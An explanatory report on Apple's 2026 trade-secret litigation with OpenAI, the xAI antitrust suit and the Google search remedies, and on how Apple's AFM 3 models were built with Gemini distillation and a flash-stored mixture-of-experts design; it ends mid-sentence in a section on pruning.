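### Apple's lawsuit over hardware

On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI in federal court in California, accusing it of stealing trade secrets, meaning confidential information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. In a footnote to its complaint, Apple (2026) states that the written agreement on ChatGPT's integration into Siri "is not at issue here" and has no connection to the alleged theft.

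The suit concerns the devices OpenAI wants to sell. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying io Products, a start-up founded by former Apple executives, for about $6.5 billion. Apple says more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI. Bloomberg has reported that OpenAI's first device will be a doughnut-shaped smart speaker costing more than $300.

Apple named two of those former employees as defendants, along with OpenAI and io. One of the two is Chang Liu, an engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026. Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop and found in February that a software fault still gave access to Apple's file storage. Liu allegedly wrote to a colleague who was still at Apple, "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," and then downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages.

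The other is Tang Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple, led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. According to the complaint, Tan used a secret Apple project name to question job candidates about an unannounced product, and told some who still worked at Apple to bring "Actual parts" to their interviews. Apple also alleges that OpenAI got an Apple supplier to use a secret metal-finishing technique by leading the supplier to believe Apple had agreed.

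Apple brought four claims under the federal trade-secrets law and two for breach of contract, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*. Apple wants damages, the return of its information and a ban on using it.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is legal in California, but that taking confidential documents and using them at OpenAI would not be (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026). Apple's case therefore depends less on how many people left than on what they took and whether OpenAI used it. Apple has its own records of Liu's downloads, but it acknowledges in the complaint that it can see almost nothing of what happened inside OpenAI.

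### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI said it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets. In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), it published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu, who had already left, where to find files and how certain components worked. Liu answered. In March, one person on a group message called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to be removed. OpenAI argues that Apple often fails to shut off access for people who leave.

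The messages show that some Apple employees were themselves careless about confidentiality, but do not explain the downloads. Apple dates Liu's discovery of the open file storage to around February 9, and the published messages include none between January 31 and February 14.

OpenAI also challenged the claim in Apple's complaint that Apple wrote to OpenAI in February and never got a response. The emails show that Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, wrote to OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, on February 23. Minutes later, Gross thanked Chang for a phone call that had never taken place, because he had confused Chang with a former Apple employee named Wang. Chang wrote to Apple that evening to ask whether Gross represented it, and Apple confirmed two days later that he did. Apple was therefore wrong to say that OpenAI never responded. But the subject line of Gross's first email was about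 former Apple employees keeping confidential information, so OpenAI knew of a concern five months before the suit. OpenAI says Apple did not raise the specific allegations then.

On August 5, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the suit was really about Apple's difficulty retaining engineers and keeping up in AI, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026).

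### The injunction and the countersuit

On August 3, Apple requested a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while the case is pending, to bar OpenAI, Liu and Tan from obtaining, using or disclosing the disputed information. A trade-secret case can take years, and without an injunction a competitor could put the secret into a finished product before the case ends. Apple had first offered to drop the request if OpenAI accepted five conditions, which included preserving all evidence and allowing inspections of devices, email and cloud storage, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit*. On August 31, OpenAI called Apple's allegations a "witch hunt" and blamed Apple's "sloppy procedures". Apple told the court the same day that OpenAI was destroying evidence.

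Judge Edward Davila has mostly sided with Apple so far. On October 13, he ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly and called Apple's worries about the preservation of evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. At a hearing the next day, he said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, but that Apple's proposal to inspect every device and file store that held its secrets was a "huge ask" (Bloomberg, in Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). Apple's lawyer replied that Apple would inspect only a small number of employees, because OpenAI had "a few bad apples" and not 400. Apple's complaint had alleged more broadly that there was theft "at every level" of OpenAI.

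OpenAI had meanwhile agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination, according to Levytam (2026) in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. The agreement was not an admission, and it would change little for OpenAI if, as it maintains, it was not using the information. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reports that later that month the court ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruiting and its employees' use of devices.

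OpenAI countersued on November 27. It alleges that an employee who left Apple for OpenAI and returned six months later had sent more than a hundred confidential files, including pictures of an unreleased device, to personal accounts. OpenAI says the employee presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. It also accuses Apple of pressuring suppliers not to work with OpenAI and of using employment practices to "trap" people who want to leave.

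Apple denies the counterclaims. When OpenAI first made the accusation about the files in October, Apple said it had found no evidence to support it. In November, Apple said the court had ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). Davila may have granted the injunction by then, or may only have turned OpenAI's October promise into a binding order, but either measure would be provisional. No court has yet decided whether either company stole from the other.

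### ChatGPT and other chatbots in iOS 27

Apple kept ChatGPT in its software after suing OpenAI. Its support pages still listed the chatbot as available in Siri, the writing tools, the Image Playground app and Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about the camera's view, according to Dayanand in *Why Apple sued OpenAI and what it means for iPhone users*.

iOS 27 has a separate Siri app that looks like a chatbot, with a box for typing, attachments and a list of past conversations. It uses Siri AI unless the user chooses otherwise. In the version available in June 2026, a user could hold a finger on the text box, tap "Ask…" and choose ChatGPT from a menu, as Mendes (2026) described in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*. In 2024 Apple had presented ChatGPT as help for questions that Siri could not answer. The menu made it an alternative that people could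 choose from the start, although they had to know about the long press to find it.

Siri and ChatGPT were the only choices in that June version. Bloomberg had reported in May that Apple was planning a feature called Extensions, which would let Siri use other chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. MacRumors wrote that this might even help OpenAI by making the choice of chatbot easier to notice. People can also use the Claude and Gemini apps outside Siri.

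## Elon Musk's criticism and the antitrust questions

On the day Apple and Google announced their agreement, Elon Musk called it "an unreasonable concentration of power for Google" in a post on X. He objected because Google also has Android and the Chrome browser, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Slams Apple-Google AI Deal as 'Unreasonable' Power Grab*.

Musk has a direct interest in the matter because his company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that competes with Gemini and ChatGPT. As National Herald's *Elon Musk calls Apple‑Google AI tie‑up ‘unreasonable concentration of power’* pointed out, xAI was already suing Apple over the integration of ChatGPT, and it would gain if Apple had to open Siri to more suppliers. His criticism could still be right, and legal commentators who don't sell chatbots have made similar arguments.

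### One supplier behind both phone assistants

Musk did not develop his one-sentence criticism, but a stronger case can be made for it. Nearly every smartphone in the United States runs either Apple's software or Android. Google builds Gemini into Android, and Apple now bases its own models on Gemini, so Google's technology is behind the built-in assistants on both systems. Google also runs the dominant search engine and the most popular browser, two of the other main ways to look something up. If people start asking assistants the questions they used to type into a search box, Google would be supplying the replacement for its own search engine.

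Apple was also one of the few companies with enough money and customers to become a serious competitor in AI models. In Bloomberg Government's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech's Antitrust Catch-22* (2026), Madhavi Singh, deputy director of an antitrust research project at Yale, asks whether Apple will still want to build a competing model or work with another supplier now that it can use Google's. A court already found, in the US government's search case against Google, that Google's payments had reduced Apple's incentive to develop a search engine. However, Tim Cook said Apple would continue some AI work of its own, and its executives reportedly saw the arrangement with Google as temporary.

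Google has less control over Siri AI, however, than over the Gemini assistant it runs on Android, because Apple runs Siri AI and sets its rules. Google could raise the price it charges Apple or refuse to renew the contract, but it has no evident way to change Siri's answers from day to day. It may influence them indirectly, through tendencies that Apple's models acquired from Gemini.

### How well the replies hold up

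Defenders of the agreement can point out that neither company has disclosed any exclusivity and that Apple kept ChatGPT in its software, although the unpublished contract may contain narrower restrictions. Singh thinks formal exclusivity matters less than which product people get by default. Google's search agreements with Apple also left users free to choose another search engine, but few did. Judge Amit Mehta still ruled in 2024 that the agreements were anticompetitive, reasoning that a contract can be exclusive in effect if it closes off a significant share of the ways to reach customers. A model is also harder to replace than a search engine. iPhone owners can change Safari's search engine with a few taps and can ask ChatGPT questions, but they cannot choose which model Siri AI uses to search messages or operate apps.

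Apple could answer that this is ordinary product design, since customers do not choose the supplier of an iPhone's camera lens either. Singh replies that the comparison works only if a model is a mere component. Unlike a lens, a model inside an assistant can affect which restaurant or news source the user hears about. But Apple's further training and its own software also affect those answers, so Google has less influence over them than over the results of a search engine it runs by itself.

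Siri AI does not carry Google's name, but that does little to settle the matter. It limits one advantage Google got from search, where people saw its brand every day and came to prefer it. Users who like Siri AI have no particular reason to install the Gemini app. However, a supplier can have a strong bargaining position without its name on the product, and customers who don't know who supplies a model cannot easily object to the choice.

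The companies' best reply is that they said Apple Intelligence would stay on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute. If that system works as designed, Google cannot learn from what people ask Siri, so it cannot repeat the cycle that strengthened its search engine. Being the default search engine gave Google a constant supply of searches and clicks. Google used these to improve its results, which attracted more users.

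Natalia Kapani Ten Eyck, a Harvard law student, writes in *Did the DOJ already destroy Google’s AI Advantage?* that the agreement gives Google continued access to Apple users' data through Siri. Apple's published design for Private Cloud Compute contradicts that, although the contract's clauses on data are secret. Google still receives the searches people make in Safari, but under the separate search agreement.

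Other chatbots also remain available on the iPhone as apps, and ChatGPT is available inside Siri too. That matters a good deal now because, as Singh acknowledges, most people use AI through separate apps and websites. It would matter less if most people came to use AI through assistants that can read their messages and act in their apps, because a separate chatbot app has less access to messages and other apps.

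### The suit by X Corp and xAI

Musk's companies had attacked Apple's previous AI partnership on similar grounds. On August 25, 2025, X Corp, which runs the social network X, and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. They asked for billions of dollars in damages and an order to end what they called an anticompetitive scheme.

X Corp. and xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Apple of monopolizing smartphones, with 65 percent of the market, and OpenAI of monopolizing chatbots, with at least 80 percent. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had only a few percent. X and xAI argue that Apple and OpenAI each used the other to protect its own position.

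Their argument about chatbots is based on ChatGPT having been the only one built into the iPhone. They call this an exclusive arrangement and say it gave OpenAI billions of requests from hundreds of millions of phones. They argue that more requests help a developer train a better chatbot, which attracts more users, who send more requests. Competitors without access to the iPhone's requests therefore fall further and further behind. The companies also accuse Apple of ranking competing chatbots lower in the App Store and delaying the review of their updates.

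The argument about smartphones depends on "super apps", which combine services such as messaging, shopping and payments. A person who does almost everything in one super app can switch to a cheaper phone and keep using the app. X Corp and xAI say they are building super apps centered on chatbots. They allege that Apple helped OpenAI hold back other chatbots so that no super app would threaten the iPhone, leaving customers with fewer choices and more expensive phones.

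This second part is less convincing. If Apple feared that a chatbot would replace the iPhone, it had little reason to promote the most popular chatbot. OpenAI later announced plans for its own devices, and Apple and OpenAI are now suing each other. X Corp and xAI could answer that the partners' interests diverged only after the partnership had harmed everyone else.

Apple and OpenAI said that no exclusive deal prevented Apple from adding other chatbots to Siri, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025). Apple's lawyers called xAI's claims "speculation on top of speculation" when they asked the court to dismiss the case (MacRumors, *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal*, 2025). Users also had to turn on the ChatGPT feature. Fortune (2025) noted that two other AI apps, DeepSeek and Perplexity, had previously topped the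 App Store rankings. That counts against Musk's claim that Apple kept every AI app but OpenAI's out of first place, though Apple could have treated Grok worse than the others.

xAI does have one fact that would help it if the evidence bears it out. It says it asked Apple for an integration and Apple refused. A contract that permits other chatbots does little for competitors if Apple turns them all away. But a company may normally choose its partners, so xAI would still have to show that Apple refused as part of an unlawful arrangement with OpenAI.

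### How much of the market Siri could close off

Even an exclusive contract is usually lawful if competitors can reach enough customers in other ways. A rough calculation shows what xAI has to prove:

share of requests closed to competitors = iPhone owners' share of all chatbot requests × part of those requests that goes through Siri

In the 2001 Microsoft case, the federal appeals court in Washington said that an exclusive contract usually has to shut competitors out of roughly 40 to 50 percent of a market to be illegal, though less could be enough against a monopolist. Suppose iPhone owners make 65 percent of US chatbot requests, in line with the market share alleged for Apple, and send 5 percent of them through Siri. Competitors would then be shut out of about 3 percent of all requests. That share would reach 40 percent only if Siri carried about 62 percent of iPhone owners' requests.

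No public data shows how many requests ChatGPT received through Siri. OpenAI complained in May 2026 that too few people found the feature, which suggests that the number was disappointing. That helps OpenAI in this case. Even billions of requests can be a small share of the total, because people send a popular chatbot billions of messages every few days.

### Apple leaves the case

In November 2025, Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that his brief order was not a judgment on the merits and that he would consider disputed facts later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025). At that stage a judge normally assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the refusal is little indication of how strong their evidence is.

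X Corp and xAI then sought OpenAI's source code, arguing that they needed it to show that Apple could have integrated Grok too. OpenAI offered not to use source code to argue that integrating Grok was technically infeasible. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray ruled on January 22 that the code was not relevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2026). He added that Musk's companies had not first tried to get the information in less intrusive ways.

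On September 14, 2026, X Corp and xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, dropped their claims against Apple. They said they had resolved the dispute but did not explain how, and they kept their claims against OpenAI (Claims Journal, *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*, 2026). Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, reported that Pittman approved the dismissal the same day and that the companies cannot bring those claims again.

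The next day, OpenAI asked to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the claims OpenAI still faced, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. If Apple had promised Grok a place in Siri, for example, OpenAI could argue that its own contract with Apple had never excluded Grok. The court found the settlement irrelevant to the remaining case and kept it confidential (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). The public therefore does not know whether Apple paid money, changed its treatment of Grok or gave up nothing.

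Apple's exit could be expensive for OpenAI because US antitrust law triples proven damages, and one participant in an unlawful conspiracy can owe the entire amount, minus what the others paid to settle. A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the case in March 2027, according to a Reuters report cited in 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). OpenAI's lead trial lawyer will be Gary Bornstein, who also leads the game maker Epic Games' case against Apple over the App Store.

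The case is separate from two others that Musk's side lost in California, and neither loss decides whether the ChatGPT arrangement broke antitrust law. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit over OpenAI's departure from its original mission (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In June a judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit because the company had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*).

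### What the Gemini agreement does to the suit

On balance, the Gemini agreement probably helps OpenAI. If OpenAI had locked Apple into an exclusive partnership, Apple could hardly have given Google the larger job of supplying the models for Siri itself. The agreement also makes a court order against the ChatGPT arrangement less useful, because Siri no longer depends on ChatGPT for difficult questions.

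Apple's agreement with Google does not defeat X Corp and xAI's claim for past damages, which concerns events from June 2024 onward, well before Apple signed. The agreement also concerns Google's models, not its chatbot, and ChatGPT was still the only outside chatbot available in Siri in the June 2026 test version. A jury could accept that Apple was free to use Google's models and still find that it kept other chatbots out.

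Musk's criticism of Google is awkward for his companies' antitrust case. The companies told the court that OpenAI had a monopoly in chatbots, and less than five months later Musk warned that Google was becoming too powerful in AI. A strong Google makes it harder to persuade a jury that OpenAI faces no serious competition. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, however, because Musk's warning also covered phones and browsers.

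### Google's search payments to Apple

Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari. The main terms of the agreement at issue in the government's case date from 2016 and give Apple a share of the advertising revenue from Safari searches. Google paid Apple $20 billion for 2022, according to documents from the case, and Apple's share was 36 percent, according to testimony. At that rate, Google would have earned about $56 billion from Safari searches that year.

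The evidence also showed how hard it was for any other search engine to become Apple's default. Microsoft offered Apple all the revenue from Bing, and Apple still concluded that no price would justify leaving Google, according to Singh. Apple also thought Google's results were better, which Google cites in its defense.

In search, Google pays Apple to put Google's product in front of customers. For Gemini, Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year, one-twentieth of the 2022 search payments. Singh treats the Gemini agreement as a likely repeat of the search deal, but buying a part for one's own product is more ordinary than a monopolist paying for a default position, and harder to challenge in court.

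A low price could make that difference less clear. Anthropic reportedly wanted at least $1.5 billion a year from Apple. If Google accepted $500 million less than its technology was worth to keep competitors out of the iPhone, the discount would serve much the same purpose as a payment to Apple. The discount might equally reflect Google's lower costs or its wish to win a large customer, and antitrust law generally encourages discounts. Mark Gurman reported that the existing search relationship made Google more attractive financially, which suggests some connection between the two deals but does not show that one contract depends on the other.

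### The remedies decision and its limits

The US Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, and Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. In his remedies decision on September 2, 2025, he did not make Google sell Chrome, and he allowed it to keep paying Apple and others. He reasoned that cutting off the payments would badly hurt the companies that receive them.

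Mehta did bar exclusive contracts for distributing four products: Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google also may not

- make a license for its app store or another app depend on the placement of any of the four
- make payments for placing one of the four depend on placing another
- make such payments depend on keeping one of the four in place for more than a year
- stop a partner from distributing competing search engines, browsers or generative AI products at the same time.

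Mehta included the Gemini app in his remedies because the government had argued that Google could use the same methods to dominate AI. At the remedies trial in April 2025, the court heard that Google was paying Samsung to install the app on its phones. Google maintained that AI was a different and more competitive market. According to Ten Eyck, Mehta did not accept that the two markets could be separated, and he acknowledged that his remedies would affect competition in AI.

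These limits do not appear to cover the supply of models for Siri AI. Apple does not distribute the Gemini app under the January agreement, and Craig Federighi has said that Siri AI uses none of Google Assistant. Customers receive an Apple model in an Apple product. The one-year limit also concerns payments from Google, whereas Apple pays Google in this arrangement. The companies evidently saw no conflict, since they announced a multi-year agreement four months after the decision.

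The last item on the list might still apply to part of the contract. Apple is one of Google's search partners, so a clause that stopped it from offering ChatGPT or Claude alongside Siri AI would come close to what Mehta prohibited, even in a contract about models. The rule would be harder to apply to a clause that only required Apple to build Siri on Gemini, because Mehta wrote his limits for apps and default positions that a phone maker can place on a screen, and a model inside another company's software isn't placed there. Ten Eyck similarly concludes that the agreement may formally comply while still putting Google's AI at the center of Apple's devices.

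The decision could also help Google's competitors in AI, because it requires Google to share some of its search index and data on how people use its results with qualified competitors. A chatbot developer could use the index to find web pages for its answers, and the usage data to learn which pages people found helpful. On January 16, 2026, four days after the announcement with Apple, Google appealed and asked the judge to postpone the data sharing during the appeal.

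### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision letting Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that joined the case argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

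Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argued in October (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). It says Apple chose the better search engine. Google has also told the trial court that the government's proposals for carrying out the remedies go further than Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

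The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as December 9, 2026, as Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported. The court will not rule directly on the Gemini agreement, because an appeal reviews the evidence from the trial, which ended before Apple and Google signed. But if the appeal leads to a ban on payments for defaults, the companies would lose their largest financial tie, while a win for Google could remove the limits on contracts for the Gemini app.

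### Competition authorities in the US, UK and EU

The Justice Department's arguments about Gemini at the remedies trial came nine months before the agreement and concerned Google's payments to distribute the Gemini app. They show that the department worried that Google would extend its position from search to AI, but they don't show what it thinks of Apple paying Google for models.

In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for a company's conduct without finding that it broke the law. The search status covered the AI-written summaries in Google's results but, for the time being, not the Gemini assistant. Later that month, the authority gave both Apple and Google the same status for their phone software. It could use these powers if assistants become a concern, but neither decision assesses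 the agreement between Apple and Google, which came later.

The European Commission regulates both companies under the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest online platforms. On January 27, 2026, it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. Those proceedings do not cover the models Google supplies to Apple. The agreement has had less effect in the EU so far because Siri AI did not launch there on iPhones and iPads.

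A US authority that wanted to challenge the agreement would have trouble proving harm today. The law against monopolization requires evidence of anticompetitive effects, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude compete vigorously. Singh calls this a catch-22, because by the time the effects are clear enough to prove, they may be hard to reverse. The search case took nearly five years from the first complaint to a decision on remedies, and it is now in its seventh year with an appeal still pending. A similar case over Gemini, filed in 2027, could easily outlast the contract.

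## The Apple models built with Google

On June 8, 2026, at its developer conference, Apple presented the first models from its collaboration with Google. They make up the third generation of the Apple Foundation Models (AFM 3), which Apple described in a technical post the same day.

### The five models

| Model | Parameters | Main tasks | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | General text and image understanding | On the user's device |
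| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion work at a time | Siri's new voices, dictation, text and images | On the more capable iPhones, iPads and Macs |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Not disclosed | General requests that need a server | Private Cloud Compute (PCC), on Apple's chips |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Not disclosed | Creating and editing pictures | PCC, on Apple's chips |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Not disclosed | Complex reasoning and tasks that involve using other software | PCC, on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud |

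The D in ADM stands for diffusion, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple's new Foundation Models explained* (2026). A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. Apple adds adapters, small sets of extra parameters, to specialize the image model for particular editing tools.

On phones, AFM 3 Core Advanced requires at least an iPhone 17 Pro, according to Krause's *Apple Foundation Modelle*. The DeepLearning.AI article *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* also lists the iPhone Air. Older phones that support Apple Intelligence presumably use AFM 3 Core and the servers.

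Apple's system orchestrator, rather than the user, selects the model for each request, based on how complex the request is and how much personal information it involves. For current events, the system uses Apple's World Knowledge Service, which Craig Federighi said the company had been building for several years.

### What "based on Gemini" means

Apple and Google have described Google's contribution in several ways:

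- In their joint statement of January 2026, they said Apple's next models would be "based on" Gemini models and Google's cloud technology.
- At the June keynote, Apple said it had developed the models with Google using the technologies behind Gemini, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*.
- In its technical post, Apple called the models "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and did not mention Gemini.
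- At a talk for journalists after the keynote, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said Apple had trained four of the models on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models".

Subramanya's statement, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, is the most specific account. By this account, Apple used distillation, with Gemini as the teacher, to train the four models that run on Apple's chips.

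MacRumors concluded from Subramanya's remarks that Google's contribution was "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". This often-quoted wording seems to be the journalist's, since Subramanya did not use the word "distillation" in the quoted remarks. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes the phrase as Subramanya's, apparently by mistake. The conclusion is sound, and AppleInsider, reporting on the same talk, also wrote that Apple had used distillation.

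Apple had used distillation before, with one of its own models as the teacher. Apple (2025) describes training a small on-device model on about 14 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Apple then expanded it into a larger model and trained that on another trillion tokens. It then repeated the last tenth of the small model's training with the larger model as the teacher, using the scores the teacher gave to possible next tokens. Apple could use a much stronger model as the teacher for AFM 3.

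The word "refined" suggests Apple used Gemini's outputs after the models' basic training. Apple says all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialized them, but it has not explained where that foundation came from. Apple also says it greatly expanded its pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general data. That suggests Apple trained the foundation itself, though it could have started from parameters supplied by Google.

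One piece of outside evidence is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens from a fixed list. Julien Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, tested AFM 3 Core Advanced on a MacBook Pro and found that it uses the list from Gemma 3, one of Google's openly available models. That list has 262,144 entries, while Apple's 2025 models used a list of about 150,000. Google has said Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 have the same tokenizer.

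A shared tokenizer makes distillation easier. If the teacher and student models use the same list of tokens, engineers can train the student directly on the probability the teacher assigns to each token. If the lists differ, they first have to match up tokens that may begin and end in different places. Apple would also have needed Google's tokenizer if it had started from Google's parameters, so Simon's finding is consistent with either method. It does not prove that Apple had special access, because anyone can download Gemma's tokenizer.

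### The origin of AFM 3 Cloud Pro

Subramanya's statement about Gemini's outputs did not cover AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the largest model. MacRumors reports that he described it separately, calling its quality "similar to Gemini frontier models". That comparison doesn't establish how Apple built the model, because either a large model trained closely on Gemini's answers or a modified version of Gemini could reach similar quality.

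Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Federighi as saying that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers". His statement does not settle whether Apple uses a version of Gemini that Google made only for Apple, since that version would not be among those models. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Google was preparing such a version, with 1.2 trillion parameters, but no public evidence shows that it became Cloud Pro.

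The common foundation is some evidence that Cloud Pro is not a modified Gemini. If Apple trained the foundation from scratch and built all five models on it, Cloud Pro is Apple's own model too. If the foundation came from Google, all five contain some of Google's work. But Apple may be using "foundation" loosely to mean shared data and methods, since it has not explained how an image generator and a 3-billion-parameter text model could share a foundation.

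Commentators have made firmer claims than the evidence supports. Willison wrote that Apple was licensing "a custom Gemini-derived model", while AppleInsider called the result "pure Apple technology and code". *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes all five models as distilled from Gemini, a stronger claim than the one in the statement MacRumors quoted.

Apple has also not disclosed which Gemini models it used, how many of their outputs it collected, or whether those included probabilities and written-out reasoning as well as finished answers. The Information's report that Apple had "complete access" to Gemini suggests it could have used all three kinds of output.

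### Google's chips and the training data

Apple trained AFM 3 in Google's cloud on the latest generation of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. In 2025 Apple had already trained its server model on 8,192 TPUs, using 13.4 trillion tokens. The "cloud technology" in the joint statement may therefore partly refer to an existing relationship, and Apple's use of TPUs does not by itself show that a model is connected to Gemini.

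After pre-training, Apple trained the models on examples of good answers and with several rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The 2025 report describes two ways of scoring answers. For math problems, software checked the result. For most other requests, a separate model predicted which answer people would prefer, based on comparisons by human graders. The graders disagreed on about 20 to 30 percent of those comparisons, mostly where requests were subjective, difficult or unclear.

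Apple lists its training data as publicly available information, data licensed or bought from others, open datasets, data from dedicated studies, and synthetic data, which is generated by software. Gemini's outputs would presumably count as synthetic. Apple has not said how much of each kind it used. It gave more detail in its 2025 report, where it said that its web crawler had covered hundreds of billions of pages and that it had gathered more than 10 billion pairs of images and descriptions. Website owners can opt out of having Apple train on their pages.

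Apple says it did not train AFM 3 on users' private data or on their interactions with its products. Later models may use such data. In October 2026, MacRumors reported that a test version of the Apple TV software contained a setting to let Apple "collect and use" people's text and audio interactions with Siri to improve its foundation models. Users would be able to permit this collection through the setting, so it does not contradict Apple's statement about AFM 3.

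### How the 20-billion-parameter model fits on a phone

Language models normally keep all their parameters in working memory. AFM 3 Core Advanced keeps all of its parameters in flash storage, where a device also stores photos and apps, and copies only some of the parameters into working memory. Flash storage is much larger than working memory but slower.

The memory needed depends on how many bits store each parameter:

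memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Apple has not said how far it compressed AFM 3. The figures in the table are estimates at either 2 bits per weight, as in Apple's 2025 on-device model, or 4 bits, a common choice for phones.

| Parameters | At 2 bits (assumed) | At 4 bits (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 billion | 5 GB | 10 GB |
| 4 billion in use | 1 GB | 2 GB |
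| 1 billion in use | 0.25 GB | 0.5 GB |

Simon's measurements support the lower figure. On the MacBook, the model's file took up 4.95 gigabytes, or 1.98 bits for each of 20 billion parameters. Two seconds after a long request, the model and its safety software held about 2.1 gigabytes of working memory. An openly available model of the same class took about 16 gigabytes on the same computer when Simon ran it in the usual way.

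Compression to 2 bits makes a model less accurate, because two bits can represent only four values. In 2025, Apple reduced the loss by simulating the rounding during training, so that the model adapted to it. The small model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, still fell from 67.8 to 64.4 percent. Apple used the same method for AFM 3 but has not published scores from before and after compression.

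Keeping parameters in flash storage would be far too slow with an ordinary mixture-of-experts design. In that design, some layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component chooses a few of them for every token. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be ready in working memory. AFM 3 Core Advanced instead chooses experts for the whole request and then keeps using them for a while:

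1. A small part of the model, which is always in working memory, reads the user's request.
2. It selects the experts that seem most useful for that request.
3. The device copies the selected experts from flash storage into working memory, unless they are already there.
4. The model combines them with "shared experts", which it uses for every request, and starts writing the answer.
5. From time to time, it makes a new selection and replaces some of the experts.

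Simon observed a new selection of experts about every 32 tokens. For a rough estimate of the time this saves, suppose each selection requires copying 0.5 gigabytes and the device reads 2 gigabytes a second from storage, so each copy takes a quarter of a second. Choosing new experts for every token of a 100-token answer would add 25 seconds of loading. Choosing them at the start and after every 32 tokens would add one second. The real delay should be shorter, because the device only needs to copy experts that have changed.

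Apple also sets the number of active parameters for each type of task. Its new voices and dictation use 1 billion, while harder tasks can use up to 4 billion. One stored model can therefore do the work of several models of different sizes.

### The research behind the design

Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed the underlying method at Apple and the University of California, Santa Barbara, and described it in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*. Pruning means removing parts of a model to make it smaller. Engineers usually do this once, so the model lacks the same parts for every task. Hou and colleagues instead trained a second, much smaller model to choose which parts to leave out for each request.

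They applied it to the feed-forward blocks, which contain most of a language model's parameters. Such a block multiplies its input, X, by one table of parameters, W₁, applies a simple function, σ, and multiplies the result by a second table, W₂. Pruning adds a list of zeros and ones, called a mask and written m:
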